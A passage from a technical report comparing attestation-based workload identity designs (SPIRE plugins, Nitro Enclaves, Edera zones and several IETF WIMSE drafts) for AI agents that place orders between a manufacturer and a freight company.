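Attestation itself adds little delay. Pontes and colleagues ran each method 30 times, and the Kubernetes token method took 73 milliseconds on average. The SEV-SNP plugin took 34 milliseconds if the signing key's certificate was already on disk, or about 2 seconds if the SPIRE Agent had to fetch it. In a separate comparison of platforms, attestation took about 0.07 seconds on AWS and Google Cloud and 0.99 seconds on Azure, where reading the report from the virtual TPM was slow.

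SEV-SNP added 1.3 seconds to the machine's boot time, and the virtual TPM added a further 20.5 seconds. Fetching the disk key took 6 seconds on every type of machine. Opening and verifying the disk took another 2 seconds, or 3.6 seconds on the machine with the virtual TPM, which could use only one processor core. These delays would matter for AI agents that start and stop within seconds, but much less for a service like B.

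Once the machine was running, processor speed fell by 0.2% and memory speed by at most 2.6%. Database operations slowed the most, by 3.6%, or 7.1% with an encrypted disk. The group did not test a language model. Opening an encrypted partition took the same time at 10 MB, 1 GB and 10 GB, because decryption happens only when a program reads the data. With a large weights file, the decryption delay would therefore come while B loads the weights.

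### What has happened to the plugin since

The Brazilian group presented its idea to SPIRE's developers in December 2022, then filed an *RFC* for an SEV-SNP node attestation plugin in SPIRE's issue tracker. The RFC sets out the workflow, threat model and chain of trust. Differences between clouds soon complicated the proposal. According to the SIG-SPIRE notes, one participant asked for AMD attestation without the hybrid plugin. The group saw three options: wait for the cloud providers to converge, build virtual TPM checks into the AMD plugin, or combine plugins. In the second half of 2024, the developers were still discussing how a server should track machines that the hybrid plugin had already admitted.

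The plugin does not appear to have become part of SPIRE. *Extend SPIRE* lists known third-party node attestors for TPMs and for OpenStack, a system for running private clouds, but none for SEV-SNP. The node attestor that SPIFFE added in December 2025 identifies Azure machines from their cloud metadata. A company that wants to use launch measurements as selectors probably still has to install and maintain the group's code, or write its own.

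Red Hat (2026) proposes another route, in which a separate service checks the TEE's evidence before releasing the certificate that the SPIRE Agent uses to log in. SPIRE needs no new plugin for this, but its server receives an ordinary certificate, with no measurement to use as a selector. According to Red Hat's unresolved request *Add support for another attestation methods*, Red Hat's own product supported only Kubernetes tokens when the request was filed, so it did not yet support this design.

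### Nitro Enclaves and Edera zones

AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, small isolated virtual machines split off from a customer's larger one. Enclaver, a tool for running programs in these enclaves, has a plugin called *spire-nitro-enclave-plugin* that uses them as a source of SPIRE identities. An enclave typically holds a single application, so the plugin treats the machine and the workload as the same thing, and Enclaver does the SPIRE Agent's job. The workload's identity comes from PCR0, a measurement that AWS defines as a hash of the enclave's image file.

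For B, this measurement would be more useful than AWS's SEV-SNP report, because the image contains B's program as well as the system beneath it. The hash would also cover any weights in the image. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* explains that an enclave has no persistent storage and no external network connection, so weights outside the image would have to come in through the customer's larger machine, and B's program would have to check them against a hash in the image. AWS's attestation document can include a public key and a nonce, which makes key binding possible. But AWS's hypervisor signs the document, so anyone relying on the result has to trust AWS.

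Edera, which sells container isolation software, does not rely on TEE hardware. It runs containers in "zones", which are virtual machines with their own kernels. A single SPIRE Agent on the host can't inspect workloads inside the zones, so Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes a design with one SPIRE Agent in each zone. When that SPIRE Agent requests to join, the SPIRE Server queries Edera's daemon on the host to check whether the daemon launched the zone. The daemon's response includes hashes of the zone's kernel and initrd, and a registration entry can require exact values for both.

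SPIRE ignores any selectors a workload has beyond those in the entry, so an entry that requires B's image still matches if other images run beside it. Edera also adds a selector for the number of images in the zone, so an operator can require B's image and no others.

Edera's *Open Standards and Zero Trust on Commodity Hardware* argues that this covers many practical threats without special processors. That is plausible if the main danger is one customer's container attacking another's. The approach does not protect against whoever controls the host, because the hypervisor and daemon that attest the zone run there. The feature is also at an early stage. Edera ships it switched off and has not yet built the federation that A and B would normally use to verify each other's names.

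### What A sees

Even if the freight company does all of this on its own servers, with the disk's hash in the initrd and the launch measurement in its registration entry, A still receives the same kind of certificate as before, with no launch measurement in it.

ControlPlane's published example shows only a selector, which an administrator reads on the SPIRE Server. However, ControlPlane also describes incorporating the report's information "into the SVID". In *Removing Cloud Providers From the Zero Trust Equation*, a talk about the same project, Kammel (2024) promises that consumers of SVIDs will be able to check the hardware properties.

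The Brazilian plugin writes the launch measurement into one certificate, which the SPIRE Agent uses to communicate with its server. The SPIRE Agent's SPIFFE ID in that certificate contains the chip's identifier, the measurement and a report number. But B presents a different certificate to A.

Pontes and colleagues count this separation as a strength. A service that accepts a SPIFFE ID doesn't need to understand AMD's reports, and a company can demand stricter proof from a remote machine than from one in its own building. But the separation also lets the freight company move B from a measured VM to an ordinary server without A noticing.

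## Trustworthy Workload Identity and attestation before issuance

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes TEEs, has a working group on credentials for software that runs inside them. The working group calls its goal Trustworthy Workload Identity. Only a workload that passes remote attestation can obtain a credential, and the services it deals with check credentials as before. A would still accept B's ordinary certificate, and the freight company's issuer would appraise B.

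The group's chair, Mark Novak, is a security architect at JPMorgan Chase. In his July 2025 IETF talk, *Trustworthy Workload Identity Extensions for WIMSE*, he describes the problem as running thousands of applications in more than a hundred jurisdictions, with several "high-risk locations". One slide quotes an unattributed demand that a company install undisclosed software on its reverse proxy, the server that receives its incoming traffic, or stop operating in the country. Such a company can't trust the machines its software runs on, and it can't rewrite thousands of applications at once.

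### Services that know nothing of attestation

*Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, 2026) starts from services that nobody can easily change. A supplier may have delivered the service as a compiled program, an authority may have to review every change, or another department with other priorities may own it. The paper's extreme case is an ancient COBOL program that communicates through virtual paper tape. A could easily be such a service, since the freight company cannot make the manufacturer install attestation software.

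In the IETF's attestation architecture, A would be the relying party and would read B's Attestation Result. The proposed solution gives that role to an "Identity Document Service", which reads the result and, if the result is acceptable, gives B whatever kind of key, certificate or token A already expects. B's software has to change to produce Evidence and generate keys, but A's does not.

The service can work in three modes:

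| Mode | What B generates and attests | What B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Key broker | An encryption key | The private signing key for a certificate B already has, or a secret that B shares with the service it calls, encrypted to B's key |
| Credential broker | An encryption key | An existing certificate or WIT and its private signing key, encrypted to B's key |
| Credential authority | A signing key | A new certificate or WIT for that key |
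| Credential authority, for bearer tokens | An encryption key | A new short-lived token, encrypted to B's key |

To attest a key, B puts the public half in its Evidence.

A broker hands out existing credentials, so it also stores their private keys, and anyone who steals them can pose as B. A credential authority that certifies B's own signing key never holds the private key. With bearer tokens, encryption protects the token only on its way to B, not after B sends it to another service.

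### Credential authority mode for B

Suppose B runs in a confidential VM on the freight company's own servers. Its prompt and its small document-reading model are on a verified disk whose hash forms part of the launch measurement. B could get its certificate like this:

1. B generates a signing key pair inside the VM.
2. B asks the secure processor for a report that contains the launch measurement, a nonce from the credential authority and a hash of B's public key.
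3. B sends the authority this Evidence with a certificate request, which it signs with the new private key.
4. The authority forwards the Evidence to the Verifier, which checks AMD's signature and compares the launch measurement with the reference value for the approved build.
5. The Verifier returns an Attestation Result that includes the attested key.
6. The authority checks that B requested a certificate for that same key, then signs one for `spiffe://freight.example/booking/b`.
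7. B presents the certificate to A, which checks the signature, name and expiry time as before.

This is the background-check order. An earlier draft, *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz, 2025), also describes a passport version, in which B fetches the Attestation Result and takes it to the authority. B then needs an extra round trip, but the company can use an existing Verifier unchanged.

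The procedure provides the key binding that is awkward to add to SPIRE. An attacker who relays B's Evidence to the authority receives a certificate for a private key that only B has, so the attacker cannot authenticate with it.

As before, new weights on the measured disk would stop B from getting its certificate after a restart, but a change to the hosted model or to a prompt stored elsewhere would not. The drafts define a workload as only the software and configuration that attestation covers, so by that definition an unmeasured prompt isn't part of B. A model that runs across several TEEs under one credential would be a "composite" workload, and *Trustworthy Workload Identity Reference Architecture* (Novak, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) leaves the details of composite workloads for later.

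Novak and colleagues propose adapting Enrollment over Secure Transport (EST), an existing protocol for obtaining certificates, to carry the messages. The hypervisor or Kubernetes could run the EST client on B's behalf without being trusted, because the server must choose the credential based on the Attestation Result and ignore the client's own login. A hijacked cluster that requested B's certificate for another program would get nothing, though the same request could succeed with ordinary SPIRE selectors.

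The protocol is unfinished. EST needs changes before it can deliver existing keys, and the protocol doesn't yet specify how to deliver bearer tokens.

### Replica workloads

When demand rises, the freight company may start hundreds of copies of B within minutes. An outside issuer could mistake so many certificate requests for a denial-of-service attack, or might require a person to approve each one. Novak and colleagues cite these problems to defend sharing one private key among many copies, a practice they admit is "unorthodox".

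*Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, 2026) describes a design in which all replicas of a workload share one credential and one signing key. Replicas run the same code with the same security-sensitive configuration and match in anything that matters for compliance, such as hardware location. Their clients can't tell them apart, so separate identities would add little.

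The company prepares the signing key and certificate before any copy of B starts. It chooses B's name, works out the Attestation Result that a genuine copy should produce, and sends them to a key store, a hardened device or service that protects keys. The key store generates the signing key and a wrapping key that encrypts it. It releases the wrapping key only to a workload with the expected Attestation Result, and nobody may change that condition afterwards. An issuer signs the certificate. The company can then send the certificate and the encrypted signing key over an untrusted network, because a thief can't use them without the wrapping key.

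Each new copy of B generates an encryption key pair in its TEE and includes the public key in its Evidence. The Verifier appraises the Evidence and puts that public key in the Attestation Result. If the result meets the release condition, the key store encrypts the wrapping key with the copy's public key. The copy decrypts the wrapping key and uses it to decrypt the shared signing key.

Novak and Birkholz call the main weakness "break-one-break-all". An intruder who extracts the signing key from one copy can pose as any of them, and the company must revoke the certificate and issue a new one. A separate key store for each part of a cloud region would limit the damage.

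A copy may also save the signing key on disk, encrypted with a key that the TEE derives from the workload's code and configuration. After a restart, the copy can recover the signing key without contacting the Verifier. This saves time but removes a chance to refuse a build that the company no longer approves.

The definition of a replica fits an AI agent less well than a simple web service. Two copies of B start with the same code and prompt. If one reads a shipping document with hidden instructions and keeps the text in its memory, the two may behave differently, and C can't tell from the shared credential which one is calling.

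### Where the identity agent runs

*WIMSE Extensions for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, 2026) compares the IETF's workload identity architecture with the needs of software in TEEs. The architecture lets an identity agent, such as the SPIRE Agent, obtain credentials for the workloads on its machine. Like Pontes and colleagues, Novak does not trust the host to establish the identity of a workload in a TEE, so the attestation must also cover any identity agent that attests and collects credentials on the workload's behalf.

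Novak's gap analysis also points out that binding a token to a key gives little protection if the key can leak from ordinary memory, and that relying parties and auditors can check nothing about a workload beyond the claims in its credential. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed the analysis as a related draft, not as a working-group document. The draft expired on 9 July.

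The point about identity agents came up again at the working group's July meeting. In a diagram in the architecture by Salowey and colleagues, an identity agent on the host sends attestation evidence to a server, collects the workloads' credentials and gives them to the workloads. According to the IETF's minutes, a participant named Mark, presumably Novak, said that the diagram lacked wording about remote attestation and that some workloads don't trust the agent. Salowey, who was presenting, accepted the point.

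The disagreement is small, because the text beside the diagram already allows an identity agent to deliver a private key encrypted so that only the workload can decrypt it. An agent that only carries encrypted messages doesn't need to be trustworthy. Novak's 2025 talk had ruled out any identity agent outside the attested workload, but the EST design allows an outside program in this role.

The enrolment draft, *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials*, is at an early stage. Its document history lists three versions between 29 June and 21 July 2026, and the third appears to be the latest. The draft isn't on the IETF's *RATS Agenda* (2026) for the attestation group's session on 22 July.

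### The case for keeping A unaware

If B's credential contained a hash of its build, A's administrators would have to approve a new hash after every release from B, and likewise for every other partner. With attestation before issuance, A needs one lasting rule that accepts B's name. In their 2025 attestation draft, Novak and colleagues call an identity stable if it stays the same through every authorised update or rollback. A component called the Claims Mapper turns technical findings into claims a business would use in its rules, such as "Payroll Application" or "Located in Germany".

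The freight company also discloses very little. A doesn't learn B's firmware or software versions, details that could help an attacker choose a known flaw to exploit. Novak and Birkholz list leaked Attestation Results as a threat for this reason.

A also gains some protection, though it does nothing new. Without attestation, a cloud provider's employee or an intruder who controls the cluster might obtain B's certificate for another program. A credential authority that checks attestation would refuse them. If the freight company is honest and mainly fears its hosting provider, this may be all the protection the company and A need.

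### What A cannot learn

As with SPIRE's certificates, A learns only that the issuer approved B, and can't tell whether the freight company attested B at all. The company also controls the Claims Mapper's policy, so it could approve a build with cheaper weights without A noticing.

Stable Attestation Results can hide changes in B from A even when the company is honest. Novak and Birkholz want the results to tolerate firmware upgrades and minor code changes that don't affect security, but they don't specify how a Verifier would recognise these. Such changes are particularly hard to identify in an AI agent, because one new sentence in B's prompt could change which customs broker it prefers.

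Their profile requires the identity to include every attribute that the relying party's access rules depend on. If A's rules depend on the exact weights, B's identity would need to include their hash, so the identity would change with every new model. A broader claim, such as "runs a model that our evaluator has approved", could stay the same across models and still be useful to A. The companies would have to agree on its meaning beforehand, and A would still rely on the issuer to apply it honestly.

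A claim can also become false while the credential is still valid. Novak and colleagues give the example of a workload that moves from Germany to France while running and keeps a credential that places it in Germany.

### Looking up where a credential came from

Novak suggests that a relying party could recover the missing information using the credential's unique identifier, which is the `jti` claim in a WIT or the serial number in a certificate. This requires no change to the credential's format.

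The 2025 reference architecture explains the idea more fully. The issuer would create a provenance record with every credential, identifying the Verifier, the criteria it applied and the issuance policy then in force, and linking to a list of the workload's components. Suppose B files a faulty customs declaration with C. An auditor could take the `jti` from C's logs, find the record and learn which build the company had approved. If the list of components included a hash of the weights, the auditor would learn that too. After an incident, this record would be much more useful than the freight company's recollection.

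But the auditor has to know where to find the record, and the drafts don't define a protocol for looking it up. Novak and colleagues also consider putting the record, or a pointer to it, inside the credential. That seems better if existing services will ignore the extra field.

The record is also only as reliable as whoever writes it, which in most deployments would be the issuer, working inside the hosting environment. The architecture recommends also entering each record in a transparency log. This would prevent the freight company from quietly rewriting a record after an incident, but not from entering a false one. The company may also encrypt the log entry, in which case the auditor needs the company's help to read it.

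For replicas, the issuer signs the credential before any copy has attested. A record made at signing can include which Attestation Result the key store will require, but not which copies later produced it. All the copies share one identifier, so the auditor would need the key store's logs to see which of them received the key, and even those logs might not show which copy called C.

A could look up the record before sending B any order data, instead of leaving that to an auditor. But A would then need software to interpret the record and a policy for judging it, and the design's main attraction was that A needed neither.

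## Two IETF drafts that send measurements with the workload's token

A provenance record helps only a company that looks it up, but two IETF drafts from 2026 put facts about the caller's software into the request itself. *Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)* (Liu, Zhu and Jin, 2026) has the issuer write hashes into the caller's WIT. *WIMSE Workload Attestation* (Reddy and Ritz, 2026) leaves the WIT unchanged and sends signed Evidence, or a Verifier's conclusion about it, in a separate HTTP header. Liu, Zhu and Jin work for Alibaba, Reddy works for Nokia, and Ritz is independent.

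Both drafts attest only the caller. When A calls B, B can learn what A is running, but A learns nothing new about B because neither draft defines anything for the response. B has its own reasons to check A, since A's requests commit the manufacturer to pay for shipments and the freight company would like to know that they come from the manufacturer's approved build of A and not from a copy that an intruder has altered.

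Neither draft has official standing. In June 2026 the IETF listed both as individual drafts related to the WIMSE working group. The Alibaba draft expired on 26 September and appears to have no second version. The Nokia draft dates from 7 June and expires on 9 December 2026 unless Reddy and Ritz renew it. Reddy presented it to the working group in July, in a five-minute slot for outside proposals, and the group does not appear to have adopted it since. The WIT specification that both drafts build on is also still changing, and Campbell and colleagues published another revision on 30 October.

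### Register hashes inside the WIT

Suppose A runs in a confidential VM that uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the Intel counterpart of AMD's SEV-SNP. The manufacturer's issuer checks the VM's Evidence and gives A a WIT with these claims, shortened here:

```
{
  "sub": "spiffe://parts.example/purchasing/a",
  "exp": (one hour after issue),
  "cnf": { "jwk": (A's public key) },
  "attested_environment": true,
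  "tee_type": "intel-tdx",
  "measurements": {
    "type": "tdx-rtmr",
    "algorithm": "sha384",
    "registers": {
      "rtmr0": "71ac...",   BIOS and bootloader
      "rtmr1": "0e5d...",   operating system loader and kernel
      "rtmr2": "c923...",   system configuration
      "rtmr3": "5b08..."    application and runtime
    },
    "summary": "sha384:e4f7..."
  },
  "evidence_ref": "https://attest.parts.example/evidence/8841"
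}
```

The notes beside the registers are the draft's descriptions. The `summary` is a hash of the four values joined together, so B can compare one string instead of four. The `attested_environment` claim means only that A's environment can produce valid Evidence, not that the Evidence passed any particular test.

A proves that it holds its key with DPoP, an OAuth standard that works much like the WPT. For each request, A signs the HTTP method, the address, a unique identifier and a hash of the WIT. Liu and colleagues chose DPoP because an older WIMSE draft required it, but the working group has since replaced that draft. An updated version of Liu and colleagues' draft would presumably use the WPT.

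B then has two ways to check A's software. In the "fast path", B verifies the two signatures and compares the claims with its own policy. For example, it might accept only TDX machines, check that the `summary` is on a list of approved builds, or reject register values known to come from a faulty build. Liu and colleagues expect this to be enough for most requests and to take less than a millisecond, though they report no data.

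In the "deep path", B also downloads the full Evidence from the address in `evidence_ref`. B appraises the Evidence as a Verifier would and confirms that its registers match those in the token. Liu and colleagues recommend this path for operations such as payments. B can cache the result for later requests from the same workload.

This arrangement avoids the unstable names that result when a company puts an image digest in a SPIFFE ID. A's name stays in `sub` and its hashes go elsewhere, so B's access rule for A can still work after a new release. A recipient that doesn't use the hashes can ignore them, since Campbell and colleagues require recipients to ignore claims they don't understand.

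B still needs reference values, because the fast path compares the registers with known-good values that B has to get from someone. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say their design works without direct access to reference values. If the manufacturer supplies them, B learns little more than whether A's build has changed. Hashes published by an outside evaluator would be more useful.

### What the four registers leave out

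The draft defines a measurement format for TDX but not yet for AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's older SGX or Arm's equivalent. The freight company's confidential VM runs on AMD hardware, so B could not use this token for its own calls to C. A recipient that does not recognize the measurement format must reject the token or fall back on the full Evidence.

Even for TDX, the token omits the register called MRTD. When a TDX VM starts, the hardware hashes its initial contents, chiefly the virtual firmware, into MRTD, which nobody can change afterwards. The four registers in the token start at zero, and software inside the VM fills them in. The firmware records the first entries, so all four are only as reliable as the firmware, and only MRTD identifies the firmware.

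If the manufacturer's hosting provider is dishonest, it could start A's VM with its own firmware, which could load a different kernel but record the hashes that a genuine start would have produced. All four registers would then hold the expected values, and B's fast check would pass. The substituted firmware would change MRTD, but B sees MRTD only in the full Evidence, so in the fast path B relies on the issuer to have checked it.

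The registers also record history. Software can't overwrite one of them. It can only extend it, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

`new value = SHA-384(old value || new measurement)`

This is a sound way to stop an intruder from erasing a record, but it is awkward for an AI agent whose prompt changes often. If A hashes each prompt into `rtmr3` as it loads it, a copy of A that has loaded yesterday's prompt and then today's will have a different value from a copy that has loaded only today's, even though both now use the same prompt. To tell these cases apart, B would need the list of measurements in order, and the draft defines no claim for that. The fast path therefore suits software that loads the same files in the same order and then doesn't change. Neither draft has a claim that names a model, so any weights that A measures at start-up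 are added to a hash without a label.

### Trusting the issuer about the key

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that B must trust the issuer to have verified the Evidence. One step in their message flow has the workload construct its own WIT, which would make the registers only A's description of itself, but under their trust assumptions the issuer is supposed to construct it. Alibaba already sells something similar. According to Alibaba Cloud's *How remote attestation works*, its attestation service issues login tokens to confidential machines, and a recipient such as AWS's access system checks them in the ordinary way, without reading any Evidence.

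The harder problem is that B can't tell whether A's private key is inside the VM whose registers appear in the token. B knows only that the sender of the request holds the key. An administrator at the manufacturer could generate a key on a laptop and have the issuer certify it alongside the genuine VM's register values. The administrator could then call B from the laptop with a valid token and proof.

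The deep path doesn't help with this. The full Evidence would show that a genuine VM exists somewhere, but the draft doesn't require the Evidence to contain the key, so B has nothing to match the key against. Liu and colleagues leave it to the issuer to bind the key to the Evidence, and say a future version may let recipients verify that binding themselves.

Their example token also lacks the `cnf` claim, possibly by oversight. The WIT specification requires this claim, and the token above includes it. A DPoP proof comes with the public key needed to check it, and B is supposed to compare that key with the one in the token. Without `cnf`, B has no key in the token to compare it with, so a WIT that followed the example exactly would be a bearer token. Anyone who copied it from a log could make a new key pair, sign a new proof over the copied token and pass as A.

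### Evidence in a header of its own

Reddy and Ritz address a different problem. Many companies put a proxy in front of their services that decrypts incoming TLS traffic and opens a second connection to the workload. Methods that tie Evidence to a TLS connection don't work with such a proxy, because the caller's connection ends there. The WIT and WPT are sent in HTTP headers, which pass through the proxy, so Reddy and Ritz send the attestation in an HTTP header too.

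A generates its key pair, K, inside the TEE at start-up and gets a WIT for it. A call to B then has these headers, shown with the contents that matter:

```
POST /bookings
Host: b.freight.example

Workload-Identity-Token: (WIT)
    name = spiffe://parts.example/purchasing/a
    key = K                      signed by the identity server

Authorization: WPT (WPT)
    address = https://b.freight.example/bookings
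    jti = Zk3f...                signed by A with K's private half

Workload-Evidence: (Evidence)
    nonce = Zk3f...
    key = K
    measurements                 signed by the TEE
```

The draft itself still uses the WPT's old header, `Workload-Proof-Token`, which Campbell and Schwenkschuster have since dropped.

Each of the three items has a different signer, and K connects them. The manufacturer's identity server asserts that K belongs to A. A's signature proves that the caller holds the private half of K. The TEE's signature shows that K belongs to a VM with these measurements, so B no longer has to rely on the identity server to know what A is running. The administrator with the laptop would fail because the genuine VM's Evidence contains a different key from the one in the laptop's WIT.

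The WPT's unique identifier, `jti`, also serves as the nonce in the Evidence. For each request, A generates the identifier, asks the TEE for Evidence that includes it, and then signs the WPT. This saves a round trip because B doesn't have to send its own nonce.

When the Evidence arrives, B and its Verifier proceed as follows:

1. B verifies the WIT and the WPT.
2. B reads the wrapper around the Evidence to find out its format and converts K from the WIT into that format.
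3. B sends the Verifier the Evidence, the `jti` and K.
4. The Verifier appraises the Evidence. It also checks that the nonce matches the `jti` and that the key in the Evidence is K.
5. B applies its own policy to the result.

The draft has a passport version as well. A sends the Evidence to a Verifier before calling B and receives an EAR, the IETF's token format for Attestation Results. A different header replaces `Workload-Evidence`:

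```
Workload-Attestation-Result: (EAR)
    eat_nonce = Zk3f...
    ear_verified_attester_key = K
    the Verifier's conclusions   signed by the Verifier
```

B's procedure changes accordingly:

1. B verifies the WIT and the WPT.
2. B verifies the EAR's signature with the Verifier's public key, which it must already have.
3. B compares `ear_verified_attester_key` with the key in the WIT. The two tokens write keys in different formats, so B has to convert them first.
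4. B checks that `eat_nonce` matches the `jti`.
5. B applies its own policy to the EAR.

B must refuse a request that contains both attestation headers.

The two versions differ in who picks the Verifier. In the first, B can use a Verifier it runs or trusts. In the second, A chooses, and B has to decide whether the Verifier the manufacturer chose is independent enough. B also sees less in the second version, because an EAR contains the Verifier's conclusions but not necessarily the hashes behind them.

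### Describing a key in hardware Evidence

The Evidence must contain K and describe how the TEE protects K's private half. The first requirement is easy to meet because a 16-byte identifier and a 32-byte hash of K fit in the free bytes of an AMD or Intel report.

The second is harder because the hardware measures a VM but not the keys that programs create inside it. A statement such as "this key cannot leave the VM" has to come from software in the VM, and B can trust it only if the measurements cover that software. Reddy and Ritz point to a companion draft that defines a format for such statements, because the existing standard for attestation tokens gives only an example with unofficial labels.

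The minutes of the IETF's July meeting record a similar objection. A participant named Hank B., presumably Henk Birkholz, a co-author of the IETF's attestation architecture, called the combination of platform and key complicated or impossible. "Impossible" seems too strong when A runs in a confidential VM with a fully measured disk, but it is closer to accurate on a cloud machine whose launch measurement covers only firmware.

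### A nonce that the caller chooses

Here the nonce comes from A, the party being checked, rather than from B or its Verifier. A matching nonce shows that the TEE signed the Evidence for this identifier, but not when. A could generate a thousand identifiers in the morning, collect Evidence for each and use them through the day. Software that B has reason to trust wouldn't do this, but B is checking because it doesn't yet know what A is running, and Evidence collected in the morning can't show what A loaded at noon. In the passport version, B could reduce this risk by also checking when the Verifier issued the EAR.

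At the July meeting, a participant named Usama, presumably Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, objected that the Evidence must be tied to the session and mentioned a related vulnerability. It was probably the one that Mihalcea cites in CoCoS, a confidential computing system for AI. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), CoCoS bound its Evidence to a temporary TLS key but not to the TLS channel, so an attacker who extracted that key could divert the session to another machine, and the client would accept it. Sardar discussed the same class of attack on the mailing list of the IETF's TLS working group, in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*.

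Reddy replied that each request has a unique nonce, which binds the Evidence to the request. This is only partly right. Suppose an attacker has stolen K's private key and also controls a proxy between A and B. The attacker copies the Evidence from one of A's genuine requests, then signs a new WPT with the same `jti` but the address of another of the manufacturer's suppliers. That supplier finds that the nonce and key match and that it has never seen the `jti`, so it accepts an order that A never placed. Using a hash of the `jti` and the address as the nonce would prevent this attack, though the attacker could still replace A's request to B with a different one.

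Even without the key, a malicious proxy can change the body of A's request, because the WPT doesn't protect it. B might then receive genuine, fresh Evidence about A with an order for the wrong port. Reddy and Ritz say their headers also work with the HTTP-signature alternative, which can cover the body. But both of their procedures use the WPT's `jti`, which an HTTP signature doesn't have. The nonce in the working group's HTTP-signature draft could replace it, but Reddy and Ritz would need to specify this in their next version.

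### When a proxy removes the header

A proxy that wants to hide the state of A's platform can also delete the attestation header. The WIT and WPT remain valid, and the request looks like one from a workload that doesn't support attestation. Reddy and Ritz forbid proxies to delete the header, but a malicious proxy will ignore that rule, so the real defence is B's response. If B's policy requires attestation, B must reject any request without a valid attestation header with a 403 error.

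That works if B requires attestation from every caller. But some of the freight company's customers will have TEEs and others won't, and a rule that accepts attestation where available gives no protection. B would therefore need to record which callers' names require attestation.

The WPT's `oth` claim, which holds hashes of other tokens in the request, is a possible remedy that Reddy and Ritz don't use. If A put a hash of the Evidence or the EAR there and a proxy removed the header, the WPT would still contain a hash that matched nothing in the request. A can include the hash because it signs the WPT last.

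Claims inside a WIT don't have this weakness, since deleting one breaks the issuer's signature. A proxy also can't substitute an older WIT that lacks the claims, because it would need a proof signed with that WIT's key. A itself could make the substitution if the issuer had also given it an unattested token. Liu and colleagues tell B to skip attestation checks when `attested_environment` is false or missing, so B again needs a rule requiring A to attest every time.

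### One attestation an hour or one for each request

The WIT in the Alibaba draft's example lasts an hour. The hashes describe A when the token was issued, so B may be relying on measurements up to an hour old. If A loads a new prompt 10 minutes after receiving its token, B won't see the change for another 50 minutes.

The Nokia draft has the opposite problem, because every request needs a new `jti` and therefore new Evidence. This is true even of the passport version, although people usually choose a passport so that the holder can show it many times. A can't reuse an EAR because its `eat_nonce` matches only one WPT. A therefore has to contact the Verifier before every call, and if the Verifier is down, A can't call B.

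Reddy and Ritz give no timings. The nearest measurements come from the SPIRE plugin by Pontes and colleagues, whose times cover a complete attestation, including the exchange with the server. If A makes 1,000 calls in an hour, one after another, those times imply the following:

| Platform in the plugin tests | Time for one attestation | Alibaba draft, one-hour token | Nokia draft, one per request |
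|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers, certificate on disk | 34 milliseconds | 0.03 seconds an hour | 34 seconds an hour |
| AWS or Google Cloud | about 70 milliseconds | 0.07 seconds an hour | 70 seconds an hour |
| Azure | 990 milliseconds | 1 second an hour | 16.5 minutes an hour |

These figures are rough, because the tests used AMD hardware and a dedicated Verifier might be faster or slower than a SPIRE Server. The delays in the first two rows are probably tolerable for an AI agent, since a single call to a large language model often takes seconds. The delay would matter more if A made hundreds of short tool calls for each order. It could also grow under load, because one secure processor on an AMD chip serves all the VMs on that machine.

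Size is another drawback. Liu and colleagues estimate that their token takes 800 to 1,200 bytes. With full-length hashes and the RSA signature they mention, their example comes to about 1,600 bytes, which is still small for an HTTP header. They advise against putting full Evidence in a token because headers have limited room, which is a fair criticism of the Nokia draft's first version. An AMD report is 1,184 bytes without certificates. A TDX report with its certificates is roughly 5,000 bytes, or nearly 6,700 once encoded as text. Many web servers accept only about 8,000 bytes in a header by default. An EAR should be much smaller than a TDX report with its certificates.

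Whether fresh Evidence justifies this overhead depends on what it measures. A thousand AMD reports in an hour would all contain the same launch measurement. They would show that K still belongs to a genuine VM, but they would not reveal anything about a prompt that A loaded after launch. On TDX, A can record new files as it loads them, so repeated Evidence could reveal a change within one request.

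For most calls between companies, a shorter-lived WIT seems the better choice. With a five-minute token, A would attest twelve times an hour and B's information would never be more than five minutes old. Liu and colleagues recommend short lifetimes for this reason. If the issuer also included K's binding to the TEE in the token, in a form B could verify, the Alibaba design would gain the Nokia design's main advantage with a fraction of the overhead.

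### Getting the proxy out of the way

*Bridging Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocol Proxies* (Ritz, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), posted in July, proposes another answer to the proxy problem, in which a proxy helps set up a connection and is then shut out of it. Both people who wrote the Nokia draft also worked on this paper. It isn't declared as the Nokia draft's successor, and Reddy presented the header draft later the same month.

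To apply the method, A first fetches a signed document, such as an EAR, that contains B's public encryption key. A and B then exchange random values through the proxy, each encrypted so that only the recipient can read it, and derive a shared secret from them. B sends Evidence that depends on that secret, encrypted so that the proxy can't read it. As soon as the TLS handshake ends, A starts a key update that mixes in the secret. The proxy can't compute the new keys, so from then on it can only forward encrypted data.

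Here the service that receives the call attests itself, and the caller can too. A would learn something about B before sending any order data, which neither header design offers. The proxy could also no longer read or alter the request body. But the proxy must support the method, whereas the header design needs no new proxy software. The proxy must also let the request body through unread, which a company that uses its proxy to inspect traffic for attacks may not want.

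Tying Evidence to TLS has proved difficult to get right. The IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (September 2026) lists 14 published vulnerabilities in attestation during the TLS handshake, 13 of them high or critical in severity. It also cites arguments that only a secret shared by the two ends can prevent relay attacks. Ritz and colleagues include such a secret in the Evidence, but their draft is a first version.

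### What B can check about A

The table covers a single call from A to B in which A uses a TDX machine. Forwarding any of these headers from B to C raises separate problems.

| What B wants to know | Hashes in the WIT | WIT plus downloaded Evidence | Evidence in a header | EAR in a header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the caller hold A's key? | Yes, if the WIT contains `cnf` | Yes, if the WIT contains `cnf` | Yes | Yes |
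| Is that key inside the TEE? | Only on the issuer's word | Only on the issuer's word | Yes, through B's Verifier | Yes, on the word of A's Verifier |
| Did real hardware sign the measurements? | Only on the issuer's word | Yes | Yes, through B's Verifier | On the word of A's Verifier |
| Which firmware started the VM? | No, the token omits MRTD | Yes | Yes | Only if the Verifier reports it |
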